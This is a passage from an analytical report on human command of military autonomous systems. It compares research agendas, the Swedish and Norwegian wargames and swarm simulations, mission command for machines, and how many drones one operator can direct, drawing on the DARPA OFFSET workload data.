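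- Keep evaluating the system during use, because new data may change the underlying model, and pass the results to the testers.
- Log the targeting process, in more detail for systems with higher risks.
- Collect information about malfunctions and accidents, as flight recorders do in civil aviation.

Armed forces already apply many of the toolkit's practices to other equipment, as the project acknowledges, but they lack knowledge of how much of each practice is enough. One participant recommended "tactical patience", meaning a deliberately slower pace. An officer who spends 15 seconds on each of 20 target proposals needs five minutes, and a second officer who checks them all at the same pace doubles the time to ten. The delay may be worthwhile if the second officer catches errors, but not if he just trusts the first. The toolkit gives no figures on this. Another participant in Nadibaidze's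 map would allow a rapid process when time is critical, for example against a fast incoming threat.

The map also called for a continuous connection between systems and their human operators during operations. The toolkit's six practices for these stages do not include this requirement, which jamming can make impossible to meet. A commander facing jamming would still have to choose between recalling the munition before it loses contact and letting it continue without supervision.

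Participants in the AutoPractices Project said more about the early stages than about use. Eleven of the 54 sets of practices belong to the stage before development, compared with six for the command and employment stages combined. The project takes this as a sign that early decisions matter most. That may be right, since a display or an off switch has to be in the design before anyone can use it. But the participants may have known more about policy and design than about commanding these systems in combat. The project chose not to publish how many came from each profession, so readers can't tell which explanation is better.

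### Workload, displays and trust

Pilling wants designers to reduce the mental load on operators, keep them engaged enough to know what is going on and show them how uncertain the machine is. These aims can conflict, because a supervisor with little to do may stop paying attention, while one who sees a probability beside every object has more to read. The AutoPractices Project describes the same trade-off between too little information and overload, and advises decision-makers to address it before development begins. It prefers displays that offer several courses of action, because a display that nudges people towards a single answer makes them less likely to consider others. It also suggests modelling users' stress and fatigue when designing the display.

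Such advice helps designers choose what to test, but it does not establish whether a tired officer makes better decisions with three options than with one. Researchers could find out by giving officers the same scenarios with different displays and counting the errors. British and Danish studies of command systems have examined related design problems.

Operators can trust a system too little or too much. Pilling worries mainly that they will abandon a system they don't trust. The AutoPractices participants also fear that people will accept whatever the machine proposes. They propose "appropriate calibration", which means relying on a system where it is reliable and checking it where it isn't. This requires knowing where the system is reliable, and a test as short as Ukraine's trial of guidance software gives little idea of that.

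Training is the most commonly proposed remedy. Stumborg and colleagues want everyone who develops or uses a system to understand it well enough to carry out their responsibilities. The AutoPractices toolkit recommends continuous, hands-on training that includes ambiguous cases and outright failures, as well as teaching people about automation bias. Practice with a failing system plausibly makes users more careful. It is less obvious that a lesson about automation bias does the same, because a person can know about the bias and still approve a list too quickly when 20 more proposals are waiting.

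Supervisors' workload gets surprisingly little attention. Neither Husniaux's agenda nor the CNA dimensions give it its own heading, although the hoped-for reduction in personnel depends on how much one supervisor can handle.

### Testing single machines and groups

Every list of needs includes better testing. Pilling asked for research on how to certify autonomous systems, and Husniaux asked for reliability standards and new ways to verify these systems. Stumborg and colleagues say tests should represent the variety and complexity of the expected battlefield as far as practical. The AutoPractices participants add that armed forces should use independent testers, test again after updates and not rely solely on results from manufacturers or allies.

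Practitioners and analysts disagree about checklists. CNA hopes that its questions will turn vague ethical principles into requirements that people can measure and enforce by contract. The AutoPractices Project warns testers against merely following a checklist, because staff under pressure to deliver may tick the boxes without thinking about what could go wrong. A checklist keeps people from forgetting known requirements, such as an off switch, but it won't help them find a failure that nobody has thought of.

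Andreas Tolk shows with a small simulation in Williams and Scharre that groups of machines can produce such failures. He divided an area into six zones, like the sectors that allied forces might each watch with their own drones. The simulated drones had to cover their zone evenly, avoid collisions and keep a safe distance from drones in the next zone. No rule excluded any place, but the drones rarely visited some patches near the borders, where an enemy could have hidden. Each drone had followed its rules, so testing a single drone would not have revealed the problem.

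Tolk says this gap is easy to fix. He uses it to illustrate emergence, behaviour of a whole group that nobody wrote into the rules for its members. He wants research on whether, and how far, engineers can encourage useful emergence and prevent the harmful kind. He also suggests simulating missions before real machines carry them out. This request deserves more weight than most on these lists because a reader can see the problem happen, though only in a simple model. Real drones with overlapping cameras might not leave the same gaps.

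Tolk supports his case with a 2014 report by the US National Research Council on autonomy in civil aviation. It named four research projects as the most urgent and difficult: how adaptive systems behave, how to operate without continuous human oversight, how to use modelling and simulation, and how to verify and certify the resulting systems. Military systems evidently share some of these problems, but they also face opponents who adapt, for example by changing their camouflage once they learn what a classifier looks for.

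### Records and responsibility

A court cannot try a munition, so investigators have to trace what people decided and when. CNA's dimension "continuity of legal accountability" requires a human to be legally accountable for the system at all times, including during fast operations. Pekarev posed a research question about whom officers and citizens would hold responsible for war crimes involving autonomous weapons, and why nobody might be accountable.

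In 2015, Pilling proposed that autonomous systems should record their decisions and what led to them, as an aircraft's black box does, and that they should use a common time base. Without one, it can be hard to establish the order of events recorded by different machines. For example, one drone might log "civilians near target" at 03:14:05 and another might log its attack at 03:14:07. If their clocks can differ by five seconds, nobody can tell from these times whether the warning came before the attack. The order may decide whether a commander has to answer for ignoring a warning or an engineer for a message that arrived too late.

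The AutoPractices Project was still recommending black-box recorders in 2026. Its version may store the data remotely over a network, which would help with a munition that destroys itself on impact. Remote storage fails under jamming, which may be when investigators need the data most. The project also warns that documentation doesn't reduce risk by itself. People have to report problems honestly, and one participant in Nadibaidze's map wanted a culture in which they can report mistakes "without restraint". That is difficult in an organisation where a report may later be used as evidence in a disciplinary case.

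### Which needs recur

The table compares the lists by seven kinds of need. The Pekarev column gives the subjects of his research questions, and a dash means that a need is not among the main headings or questions.

| Need | Pilling | Husniaux, in Williams and Scharre | Stumborg and colleagues | Nadibaidze and the AutoPractices Project | Pekarev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rights | Transfer of authority between people and machines | Blurred boundaries between command levels | A degree of autonomy that people can adjust | Human intervention matched to risk | Life-and-death decisions by people and machines |
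| Workload | Lower mental load | — | — | Overload, stress and fatigue | — |
| Interfaces | Display of uncertainty | Cooperation in human-machine teams | Human judgement in human-machine teams | Displays that reveal errors and offer options | — |
| Trust and training | Maintaining trust | Trust and training systems | Education for everyone involved | Continuous training and calibrated trust | Uncertainty about how algorithms reason |
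| Communications | Standards for integrating systems | Machine-to-machine networks and protection from hijacking | Preventing loss of control | Continuous connection (map only) and cybersecurity | — |
| Testing | Certification and measures of effectiveness | Verification and reliability standards | Tests that match the battlefield | Independent tests, repeated after updates | — |
| Responsibility | Black-box recording | Auditing | Unbroken legal accountability and logs | Logs that trace decisions to people | Blame for war crimes |

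Testing and the recording of decisions appear in the Australian, NATO, American and Danish lists, which span 11 years. The lists are not independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence. CNA took its questions from earlier publications, and the AutoPractices team began its analysis with nine provisional themes from the literature, although it says these did not determine the results. A concern raised in one influential article can reach several lists without anyone observing it again.

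It is harder to tell which needs only practitioners name, because the AutoPractices map quotes most participants by number, so a reader can't separate a colonel's answer from a law professor's. Some of its points do sound like they come from people who work with equipment and suppliers. One participant wanted contracts that let users demand changes at no extra cost if a system drifts beyond what they can control. Others worried that officers will lose skills they no longer practise. Neither point is among the CNA dimensions or in Husniaux's agenda. Consultation seems to bring out everyday work problems that a review of publications can miss, though this comparison can't prove that soldiers raised them.

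### Older needs that later work has met

Some older requests have been at least partly met. The NATO volume and CNA both called for common terminology, and the United Nations expert group's 2026 definition partly provides it. Husniaux also foresaw that forces would have to counter autonomous systems without relying on jamming. Ukraine's interceptor drones are one way to do this, since they can stop a drone by hitting it, whether or not it has a radio link.

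Testing has advanced less. Ukraine's common test of guidance software was a step towards the certification Pilling wanted, but its conditions were far less realistic than CNA asked for. The recent American audit of military AI projects showed that monitoring during use also remains uncertain.

Pilling's request for measures of automation and its effectiveness may be the most important one still unmet. For example, outsiders can't calculate how often a ground robot completes its mission until Ukraine's defence ministry publishes the number of failed missions as well as successful ones.

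## At which level should autonomous units be commanded?

Husniaux expected autonomy to blur the boundaries between command levels, and an army faces this problem as soon as it decides which commander gets the machines. A platoon has around 30 soldiers or three or four armoured vehicles. Three or four platoons form a company, several companies a battalion, and several battalions a brigade. The army could assign a group of autonomous or semi-autonomous vehicles to a commander at any of these levels, keep them in a specialist unit that supports the others, or let a distant headquarters direct them over a network.

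The law only slightly limits the level at which autonomous units can be commanded. According to *Meaningful human command* (2023), a text on moral and legal responsibility for autonomous weapons, every military unit, human or machine, must be under the command of a member of the armed forces. An army may pass a munition from one company to another during a battle, but the munition must have a commander at all times.

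### What each level can offer

Suppose the company at the river also has four ground robots with machine guns. The platoon commander on the near bank knows which track turns to mud after rain and where her soldiers are lying, so she can place a robot quickly and well. But she is also leading those soldiers under fire, and she has no mechanic. The captain knows the ground less well, but he can move robots between platoons and may be able to spare an operator and a vehicle for them. The battalion has workshops, spare parts and a planning staff, but its information about the near bank comes from maps and reports, and the soldiers may have moved since a report sent ten minutes ago.

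A specialist unit, such as NC13 in Ukraine's Third Army Corps, brings skill and maintenance together in one place. In September 2026 the corps carried out a very small robotised air landing, in which bomber drones delivered ground robots. Captain Andreas Braw describes the landing in Militär Debatt's *Människovärde och robotiserad strid* (2026) and expects much larger operations within a few years. Crews who do nothing else can rehearse an attack like this, while an ordinary platoon could hardly find time for it alongside its other work. Specialists can also travel to where an army needs them. Ten operators from the Ukrainian drone brigade Nemesis flew for the opposing side in a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian Drone Teams 'Demolish' NATO Troops in Swedish Exercise*.

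Visiting specialists need a briefing on the terrain and the plan, and someone has to decide who gets them when two companies ask at once. This is tolerable for rare operations but awkward for daily work. Daniel Löwenhamn, a Swedish soldier, reports in *Om maskiner och manöver* (Militär Debatt, 2026) that Ukrainian ground robots completed just over 171,000 supply and evacuation missions in the first ten months of 2026, or about 560 a day. If infantry units had to request a specialist team for each mission, the requests alone would be a burden.

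A higher headquarters sees the widest area and can send scarce long-range drones where they are most needed. But it knows the least about any particular track, and it needs a working link to every machine it directs.

### Swedish officers at the board

Researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) asked officers about part of this choice in four workshops and reported the results in *Consequences for Command and Control of Semi-Autonomous Systems for Mechanized Warfare*, a presentation by Oskarsson, Svenmarck and colleagues. Previous studies of semi-autonomous units had used interviews and simulators, and the simulator studies focused on interaction, for example by voice command. The researchers used wargaming because such systems were not yet deployed or existed only as concepts, and because they wanted officers to take part.

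FOI's *UNI-KASS* describes the board game for mechanised warfare that the researchers used. Hexagonal tiles represent different kinds of terrain. Blue and red players move their units, and game administrators use probabilities to determine which units the opponent detects and how each fight ends. A game normally takes an hour and a half. The researchers can change the terrain, scenario and pieces to suit their question.

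A small unarmed drone could move six tiles per move. An infantry fighting vehicle, which carries soldiers and a cannon, and a heavy, armed, uncrewed ground vehicle could each move four. A medium-sized ground robot could move two, the same as a squad on foot. Over five moves, an infantry fighting vehicle would cover 20 tiles and the medium robot ten.

Three to seven officers from the Swedish Land Warfare Centre and four or five researchers took part in each workshop. The officers planned a strategy, played a game and reviewed it, then repeated these steps and ended with a general discussion. The first workshop dealt with a platoon and the second with a company. The third compared two levels of autonomy, and the fourth introduced the heavy armed vehicle.

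In the first game of the third workshop, the machines had roughly today's abilities: they could move to a position, search an area and fire on command. In the second game, which assumed future abilities, they could also cross different kinds of terrain, search an area defined by the company's own position, follow a path without being seen and carry out commands received earlier. The differences between the two games were small. The officers questioned where the ground vehicles positioned themselves and regarded autonomous targeting as much the same as a loitering munition. They found it hard to predict the effects on command and control, and wanted the machines to support the army's current combat techniques and tactics.

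Better autonomy may still be useful, because the game may have hidden much of the work it saves. Moving a piece across a board takes seconds whether the imagined vehicle drives itself or an operator has to steer it around every ditch. Oskarsson and colleagues call semi-autonomous functions a precondition for efficient use and expect them to reduce the operator's load. The functions they list are navigation, searching along a path, finding and engaging targets, and passing a target's position from a drone to a ground vehicle.

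In the fourth workshop, the officers fought a delaying battle and then a counter-attack with the heavy vehicle. They could use it for most of an infantry fighting vehicle's tasks and take greater risks with it because it had no crew, but it was worse at detecting the enemy. They considered using it as a "wingman" beside a crewed vehicle or giving it tasks of its own, and they thought a platoon could command it in much the same way as its other vehicles. This result is partly due to the game's design, which gave the heavy vehicle about the same speed, weapons and armour as the crewed one. The slower robots suited surveillance or defence from fixed positions. Their speed and cross-country ability differ from those of crewed vehicles, so somebody has to analyse the terrain for them separately.

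### A heavy load at every level

The workshops did not identify a best level for commanding autonomous units. Oskarsson and colleagues considered the platoon, the company and the battalion, and concluded that the commander would be heavily loaded at all three. At company level they considered a special command vehicle for the uncrewed systems, and asked whether this would make the systems "just another platoon". At battalion level they also considered logistics and maintenance. None of the four workshops had the battalion as its theme, so the evidence for that level is probably thinner.

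If every commander already has too much to do, moving the machines up or down the hierarchy won't solve the problem. The workshops suggest putting an operator between the commander and the machines instead. The commander gives the operator high-level orders, like those he gives his platoon commanders, and the operator handles the details. At the river, the captain would tell the operator to watch the eastern track until six, and she would choose the robots, their positions and the order in which they recharge. This protects the captain's attention but requires another trained person and probably another vehicle. An earlier project, *Mission Command for Autonomous Systems* (2015), aimed to let commanders task robots without dedicated operators or much extra mental load. Other experiments have examined how many machines an operator can handle.

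The list of what remained unknown after the workshops is long:

- which capabilities the machines need
- which functions should be semi-autonomous
- how to allocate tasks
- how to allocate decision rights
- how to pass on information

Decision rights are the most urgent of these. Suppose the operator's robot spots an enemy vehicle at the edge of a wood where a platoon is advancing. The operator has the clearest picture of the target, the platoon commander knows where her soldiers are, and the captain gave the robot its task. An army has to decide before the battle which of them may order the robot to fire, and whether the others can stop it. Pilling and Husniaux had asked for research on such questions several years before the games, which made them more concrete but did not answer them.

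### Norway's swarm of 40 drones

Halsør, Bentsen and colleagues (2024) at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) studied the same problem with aerial drones. In *Using drone swarms with manoeuvre units*, they simulated how a swarm could support mechanised units at the lowest tactical levels. Up to 40 drones were available at once, each weighing less than ten kilograms and able to fly about eight kilometres before recharging. Some carried cameras and others were loitering munitions. Uncrewed ground vehicles served as mobile bases, each with room for ten drones of either kind.

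One simulator moved the drones, and another, which the Norwegian Army also uses for training, provided the vehicles, soldiers and landscape. The operator used Valkyrie, the interface that also controls FFI's real drones. It shows every drone on a map and tints the areas they have recently examined. The operator selects a group of drones and orders it, for example, to search an area, follow a route or screen a sector against approaching enemies. The drones then divide the work among themselves, and fresh ones replace those with low batteries. When a drone detects something, the operator receives a warning and an image, and confirms or rejects the sighting.

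Usually one person controlled the swarm, another drove the ground vehicles, a third played the commander and a fourth played the enemy. The researchers used four scenarios:

- In the convoy scenario, enemy vehicles drove along a road without reacting, so that the team could test how attack drones home in on moving targets.
- In the attack scenario, a reconnaissance platoon with the swarm protected the flanks of an advancing force and looked for the enemy's front line.
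- In the defence scenario, the players guarded a base against five armed groups, only two of which meant to attack, with civilians nearby.
- In the last scenario, both sides had the same equipment and tried to find each other's command vehicle.

The commander often gave the swarm several tasks at once, which was difficult with about 40 drones but usually possible. Civilians and false alarms caused the most trouble. One operator became so absorbed in checking doubtful sightings in one area that he missed important events elsewhere. When both sides had swarms, each found the other's command vehicle and neither realised the enemy had found its own, because small drones are poor at spotting other drones. The reconnaissance platoon used the swarm to look at more places and to be surer they were safe, but it did not advance faster than the researchers would expect of a traditional platoon.

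Halsør and colleagues conclude that a swarm of small drones probably belongs with a company or even a platoon, and "definitely not higher than battalion level". Small drones have to take off near the front and can cover only a limited area, so a commander responsible for a much larger area gains little from controlling them. Swarms of larger drones belong at higher levels. This rule is sensible, but it is based on distances and battery life. The researchers did not play the same scenario with a platoon, a company and a battalion in charge and compare the results. They describe their conclusions about the future as conjectures, and they would like to repeat the experiments with larger units and more players.

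They also separate the swarm's base from its operators. The base may have to be at the front, but the operators should sit further back, since losing them could mean losing the swarm. Too much distance weakens the link, though relay drones can help. The platoon commander needs to know which areas the drones have covered, what they have found and where the targets are moving, but she should not watch the video at all.

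The swarm may also find more targets than the company can hit, so Halsør and colleagues want enough mortars, attack drones or other indirect fire at the lower levels. Without them, a captain who finds ten vehicles has to ask battalion or brigade for artillery, and the decision to attack moves up to whoever controls the artillery.

A company with a dedicated platoon or section for uncrewed systems would be consistent with both the Norwegian and Swedish studies, if the army has enough people to staff it. The Norwegian study favours command at company or platoon level, while the Swedish study found commanders at those levels overloaded. In the Norwegian attack scenario, however, the swarm belonged to a reconnaissance platoon with its own command vehicle, two armed robots, two carriers and separate players for the drones and the ground vehicles. This is close to the Swedish idea of "another platoon"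 for the machines. The main force was not an active part of the scenario, so the person playing the commander did not have to lead it as well.

Norway has since begun to put swarms into ordinary units. An army representative told Janes in November 2025 that most manoeuvre units would have swarm drones by the end of that month. According to FFI's *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, the units will test them operationally, which could show how well a captain can command a swarm and a company at the same time. In a Norwegian-Swedish trial in 2026, operators steered eight ground vehicles at once, and one command post controlled all the vehicles and drones as they tried to break through simulated enemy lines. However, the trial tested technology and not tactics, according to Forskning.no's *Disse robotene skal bryte gjennom fiendens linjer* (2026), so it provides little evidence about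 which level of command should run such a post.

### Can a machine work under mission command?

Under mission command, a commander gives an operator a purpose and leaves her the details. Some writers want to extend this principle to the machine. Curtis Michael, a US Air Force major, argues in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) that armies already have a tested way of delegating under uncertainty and should use it for autonomous weapons too. In his proposal, the commander still makes the final decision, and the arrangement depends on trust. Michael cites a survey of soldiers who direct air strikes. They considered uncrewed aircraft riskier and less trustworthy than crewed ones, but those with more experience of uncrewed aircraft were more likely to prefer them. The survey concerned drones in general, so it can't show that soldiers would come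 to trust a weapon that picks its own targets, or that they should.

Many governments and campaigners have demanded "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that this phrase assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who manages them in detail. It proposes that the person's role should move from control to command as the machines become more capable and more numerous. The commander would then state the intent, assign roles, set rules and constraints, and monitor progress.

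Robert Bunker objects in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020) that the theorists behind mission command did not imagine armed robots as subordinates. AUSA, the US Army association that published the paper, quotes him as writing that machines have no morals or emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". He calls for a full review of how AI and autonomous systems would fit into the doctrine, and asks whether people could ever fully trust machines with decisions that humans used to make.

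Hepworth and colleagues accept part of this. They consider whether a machine can comply with each principle of mission command, and for several principles they answer "Yes and No", because compliance depends on the machine's task and the people around it. They propose giving the machine a functional model of the commander's intent, but do not claim that it would understand the intent as a person would.

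How much this model can achieve depends on what the commander intends. If the brigade commander wants to keep the bridge, engineers can mark a circle on the map that no munition may strike. A lieutenant who knows why the commander wants the bridge will also avoid hitting the ramp that leads up to it, even if the ramp lies outside the circle, whereas the munition will avoid it only if somebody drew a larger circle. Bunker's objection is therefore strongest when the plan has failed and the written limits no longer fit the situation.

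Trust raises a similar difficulty. Australian doctrine, on which Hepworth and colleagues draw, treats trust as mutual and as dependent on competence in the assigned task. Testers can measure a munition's competence, at least in the conditions they try, but the munition cannot trust its commander in return. Mission command is also difficult for human armies. Nilsson (2021), in *Mission Command in a Modern Military Context*, surveyed Swedish Army officers and found its practice today "far from straightforward".

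For now, mission command probably has to stop at the last person in the chain. The captain can give the operator a purpose and expect her to adapt, but she has to turn that purpose into a task with explicit limits for the machine, because she is the last person who can notice when the task no longer serves the purpose.

### Why decisions may move upwards

Generals may end up directing swarms even when an army has assigned those swarms to captains. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, trace mission command to the nineteenth-century Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who gave his commanders broad directives because he could not control a vast battlefield in detail. Modern networks have removed much of that obstacle, and a headquarters on another continent can now watch an attack live and speak to the people carrying it out.

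Simonetti and Tripodi fear that commanders will change from coaches, who guide a team, into chess players, who move every piece. Commanders are still supposed to delegate under doctrine, but command systems let them control the battlefield in detail from far away. If everyone from the squad to the top headquarters sees the same picture of the battlefield, senior leaders will be tempted to intervene, and may bypass their own staffs and the levels of command in between. Autonomous weapons could strengthen this temptation because interference can make human subordinates resentful and less used to taking initiative, but does not have these effects on machines.

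Simonetti and Tripodi argue from history and incentives, and do not measure how often senior officers interfere. Hepworth and colleagues expect the opposite trend, with the growing quantity of data pushing armies towards decentralisation because a few people at the top can't process it all. Both effects are plausible. A general has time to watch one drone over an important bridge, but not 40 drones in each of 20 companies, so he is likely to interfere in a few conspicuous attacks and leave the rest alone. The attacks he interferes in may be the ones where he knows least about the ground.

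Jamming makes centralised control harder, because headquarters cannot direct a unit remotely without a communications link. But headquarters can still take over more of the decisions before launch. If it expects to lose contact, it has a reason to restrict every munition in advance. If it also chooses the target-recognition software for the whole army, it makes part of each captain's decision months earlier.

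An army that wants captains to keep control of their swarms can set the permissions in its command system accordingly. Brigade headquarters could see the swarm's map, but only the company's operator could give the swarm a task, unless the captain handed over control. A general could still call the captain and tell him what to order, but the order would at least go through someone who knows where the soldiers are.

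## How many autonomous systems can one person direct?

If only the company's operator may task its swarm, the company can use no more machines than that operator can direct. An operator's fan-out is the number of autonomous systems they can direct without the systems' performance falling. This number determines how many operators a commander needs, whichever commander owns the machines.

### Neglect time and interaction time

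A simple formula from research on human-robot interaction estimates fan-out, the number of systems one person can direct, from two durations. Neglect time is how long a system performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long each intervention takes, including seeing what the system needs and giving the order.

Suppose a ground robot can patrol for 90 seconds before it needs another order, and each order takes ten seconds. Once the operator has dealt with the first robot, she has 90 seconds until it needs her again. In that time she can deal with nine others, which makes ten in all:

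fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1 = (90 ÷ 10) + 1 = 10

If the robots are armed and the operator also has to spend 30 seconds checking a possible target at each intervention, interaction time rises to 40 seconds and she can direct only three robots (90 ÷ 40 + 1 = 3.25). She could direct ten again if each robot could work unattended for six minutes. The captain could instead give the checks to other people, but if each robot waits for its check, ten robots need three checkers as well as the operator. An operator who rushes, spending five seconds on each check, can direct seven robots, so a high fan-out may simply be a sign of automation bias.

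Even the lower figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes the robots need attention one after another, at regular intervals. An operator with ten robots is busy for all 100 seconds of every cycle. If one order takes her 40 seconds instead of ten, the other robots each wait an extra 30 seconds, and she has no spare time to catch up. With seven robots, she would have 30 spare seconds in each cycle.

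The formula also leaves out the time spent switching between tasks. When the operator turns from a robot at the ford to one in the village, she has to remember what the second robot was doing and why. If that takes five seconds, the unarmed robots' interaction time becomes 15 seconds and her fan-out drops from ten to seven.

Simultaneous emergencies are harder to allow for. Robots on the same track tend to need help at the same time, because the same mud, jamming or ambush affects all of them. If three armed robots need help at once and each takes 40 seconds, the third waits 80 seconds. An average neglect time of 90 seconds does not account for such moments, when the operator may matter most.

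Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that fan-out, the number of systems one person can control, depends on the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour, so a universal figure is impractical. A manufacturer who claims that one person can control 100 drones should therefore say what the drones were doing and how well they did it.

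### Four ways to direct a group

The most precise way to direct a group is to order each vehicle separately. The operator has to know where each one is, what it is doing and how much battery it has left, so her work grows with every vehicle. Julie Adams, a robotics researcher at Oregon State University, told IEEE Spectrum that in older experiments with ground robots, workload rose with the number of robots and overall performance often fell.

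Alternatively, the operator can direct one vehicle that leads the others. In January 2026 the Pentagon tested a formation in which one "brain" drone led three attack drones, which struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). The operator gives fewer orders this way, but a mistake by the leader can spread to the followers, and she has to act quickly if the enemy shoots the leader down. She also needs to know exactly what she has delegated. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone would identify what to hit, but Auterion, which supplied the software, said a human operator had designated the targets, which would make the drones semi-autonomous.

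The operator can also call a play, a behaviour that engineers or planners have prepared for several vehicles. She might order "search this building" and let the software choose the drones and their routes. In *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (engineers.scot, 2024), Adams compares the operator to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments. Using plays moves some of the work to the days before the mission, when somebody has to write and rehearse them. During the mission, the operator has to choose the right play and notice when none fits.

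The fourth way is to set a goal for the whole swarm. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), the user marks areas of interest on a tablet. The drones communicate with each other and arrange their flights so that their combined time in each area matches the priorities on the map. The researchers expected this to spare the operator from managing individual drones, but left measuring mental load to later experiments.

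An operator can set a goal quickly but may find it harder to tell whether the swarm is achieving it. If no drone has visited the wood for five minutes, the operator can't easily tell whether the swarm is about to go there, has a fault or has given the wood a low priority. Hunt and colleagues note that heat maps and similar displays can reduce workload by hiding detail, but that operators often still need access to individual robots to diagnose faults. In a five-year project called *Human interaction with intelligent systems-of-systems*, the Swedish research institute RISE and the aircraft maker Saab studied which controls, feedback and displays swarm operators need.

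### The OFFSET field exercises

The largest test of these methods with real vehicles was OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA before the current generation of AI. It held six field exercises in towns built for military training, the last at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two teams took part, each with its own swarm. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) examines whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

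In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the other team's two "swarm commanders", who were operators in this report's sense and usually worked in alternate shifts. On the main days, the commander had 81 to 93 small drones and ground robots, plus 30 to 125 simulated vehicles. The commander stood in a building with no view of the swarm and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the vehicles on a 3D model of the town. The swarm had to gather information, find an important target and secure it.

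Most missions began with a prepared plan, which the commander released in phases. The commander then called plays to follow up on what the swarm had found. The software normally chose suitable vehicles nearby, but the commander could pick them one by one.

A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate workload from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

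Of 12,181 usable estimates over 12 shifts, 377 were in the overload range. That is 3.1 per cent, though Adams and colleagues give 3.2. They answer the question in their title with "Yes!" The share varied greatly between shifts, as a selection shows:

| Shift in November 2021 | Vehicles available | Commander measured | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 13:00 | 80 simulated | First | 0.9% |
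| 11th, 15:00 | 26 simulated | First | 9.5% |
| 14th, 08:00 | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | First | 0.5% |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 real, 30 simulated | Second | 7.7% |
| 18th, 13:30 | 140 real, 50 simulated | First, sharing the work with the second | 0% |

The number of vehicles appears to predict overload poorly. On 11 November, according to the sensors, the same commander was overloaded about ten times as often with 26 simulated vehicles as with 80. But the commander rated the workload slightly lower in the shift with 26, and the team had no speech recordings that day, so the sensors may have measured something other than workload.

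### What overloaded the commanders

Both commanders said that selecting individual vehicles contributed to their high workload, and one called it "not only tedious, but error prone". Selection was hardest when they couldn't rely on the software to choose. In one shift, a commander had to launch only simulated drones while real ones stood in the same launch area, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety staff.

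Vehicles that blocked each other also added to the commander's work. Multirotor drones can take off together, but the launch area was small, and errors in their satellite positions made it effectively smaller. The area grew with each exercise, but the space per vehicle did not necessarily grow (Brown, 2023, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*). Blocked vehicles first tried to free themselves. If they failed, the commander could nudge them, stop them or give them a new task. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the team launched as many vehicles as it could, and the commander stepped in earlier than usual. During those 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the workload estimates were in overload, compared with under 5 per cent for the rest of the shift.

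Radio faults caused some of the worst periods. At one point, the positions on the display were at least 30 seconds old, and a commander said the team was "flying blind". The longest unbroken overload, on 17 November, lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The network had failed repeatedly, the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was sending orders that did not get through.

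Talking to teammates was another burden, especially when a colleague switched quickly between asking for information and asking for new tasks. A second operator doesn't necessarily halve the work. When the two commanders divided the town between them in the final shift, one felt the workload fall, but the other felt it rise because they had to tell each other what they were doing near the boundary.

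Of these causes, picking vehicles by hand lengthens interaction time, and congestion shortens the neglect time of many vehicles at once. The formula has no term for a radio network failure.

The exercise showed that one trained person can deploy and supervise around 100 vehicles, but it did not establish a fan-out, because nobody repeated the same mission with 25, 50 and 100 vehicles to see when performance began to fall. The two commanders were also developers of the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week, so ordinary soldiers might have struggled with fewer vehicles. Several other people supported the swarm by changing batteries, running the central software and watching for accidents.

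The workload estimates have weaknesses too. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a model to estimate visual workload, which one commander considered the largest part of the job. The software that estimated workload was trained on data from people supervising a single simulated aircraft. Stress raised the commanders' heart rates, which probably made their physical workload look higher than it was.

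For armed forces, the most important limit is that the targets were easy to recognise. Enemies, bombs and civilians were represented by printed tags that the vehicles' cameras could read reliably, so the commander did not have to decide from a blurred picture whether a vehicle was a tank or a bus. OFFSET's commander was therefore closer to the operator with ten robots in the worked example than to the one who could direct only three because she had to check targets. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition, or even a few live video feeds, could increase the workload, as doubtful sightings did in the Norwegian swarm simulations.

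### When the size of the swarm changes

A real swarm rarely stays the same size, because drones crash, run out of battery or arrive as reinforcements. Hunt and colleagues tested how such changes affect the person watching. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip, and the participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

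In the first experiment, 16 people watched clips of swarms of four to 20 drones. Between clips, the swarm stayed the same size or changed by two drones. After an increase, people reported a workload equal to or lower than when the size had not changed. After a decrease, they reported an equal or higher workload. Accuracy hardly changed. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a gradual increase helps people adjust, while some of the strain of a larger swarm remains after it shrinks.

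The other 18 people watched swarms of eight to 24 drones, with larger changes in swarm size. Their accuracy fell when the number of drones rose by eight and improved when it dropped by eight. The lingering effects on workload disappeared, which Hunt and colleagues explain as a kind of mental reset.

The differences were modest, and the paper reports averages with error bars but no significance tests. Software could mostly do the job of watching for missing drones, as Hunt and colleagues say, and a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Their result is still a reason not to judge workload only by the number of drones on the operator's screen. An operator who has just lost six of her 20 drones, two at a time, may feel more strained than one who started with 14.

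### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

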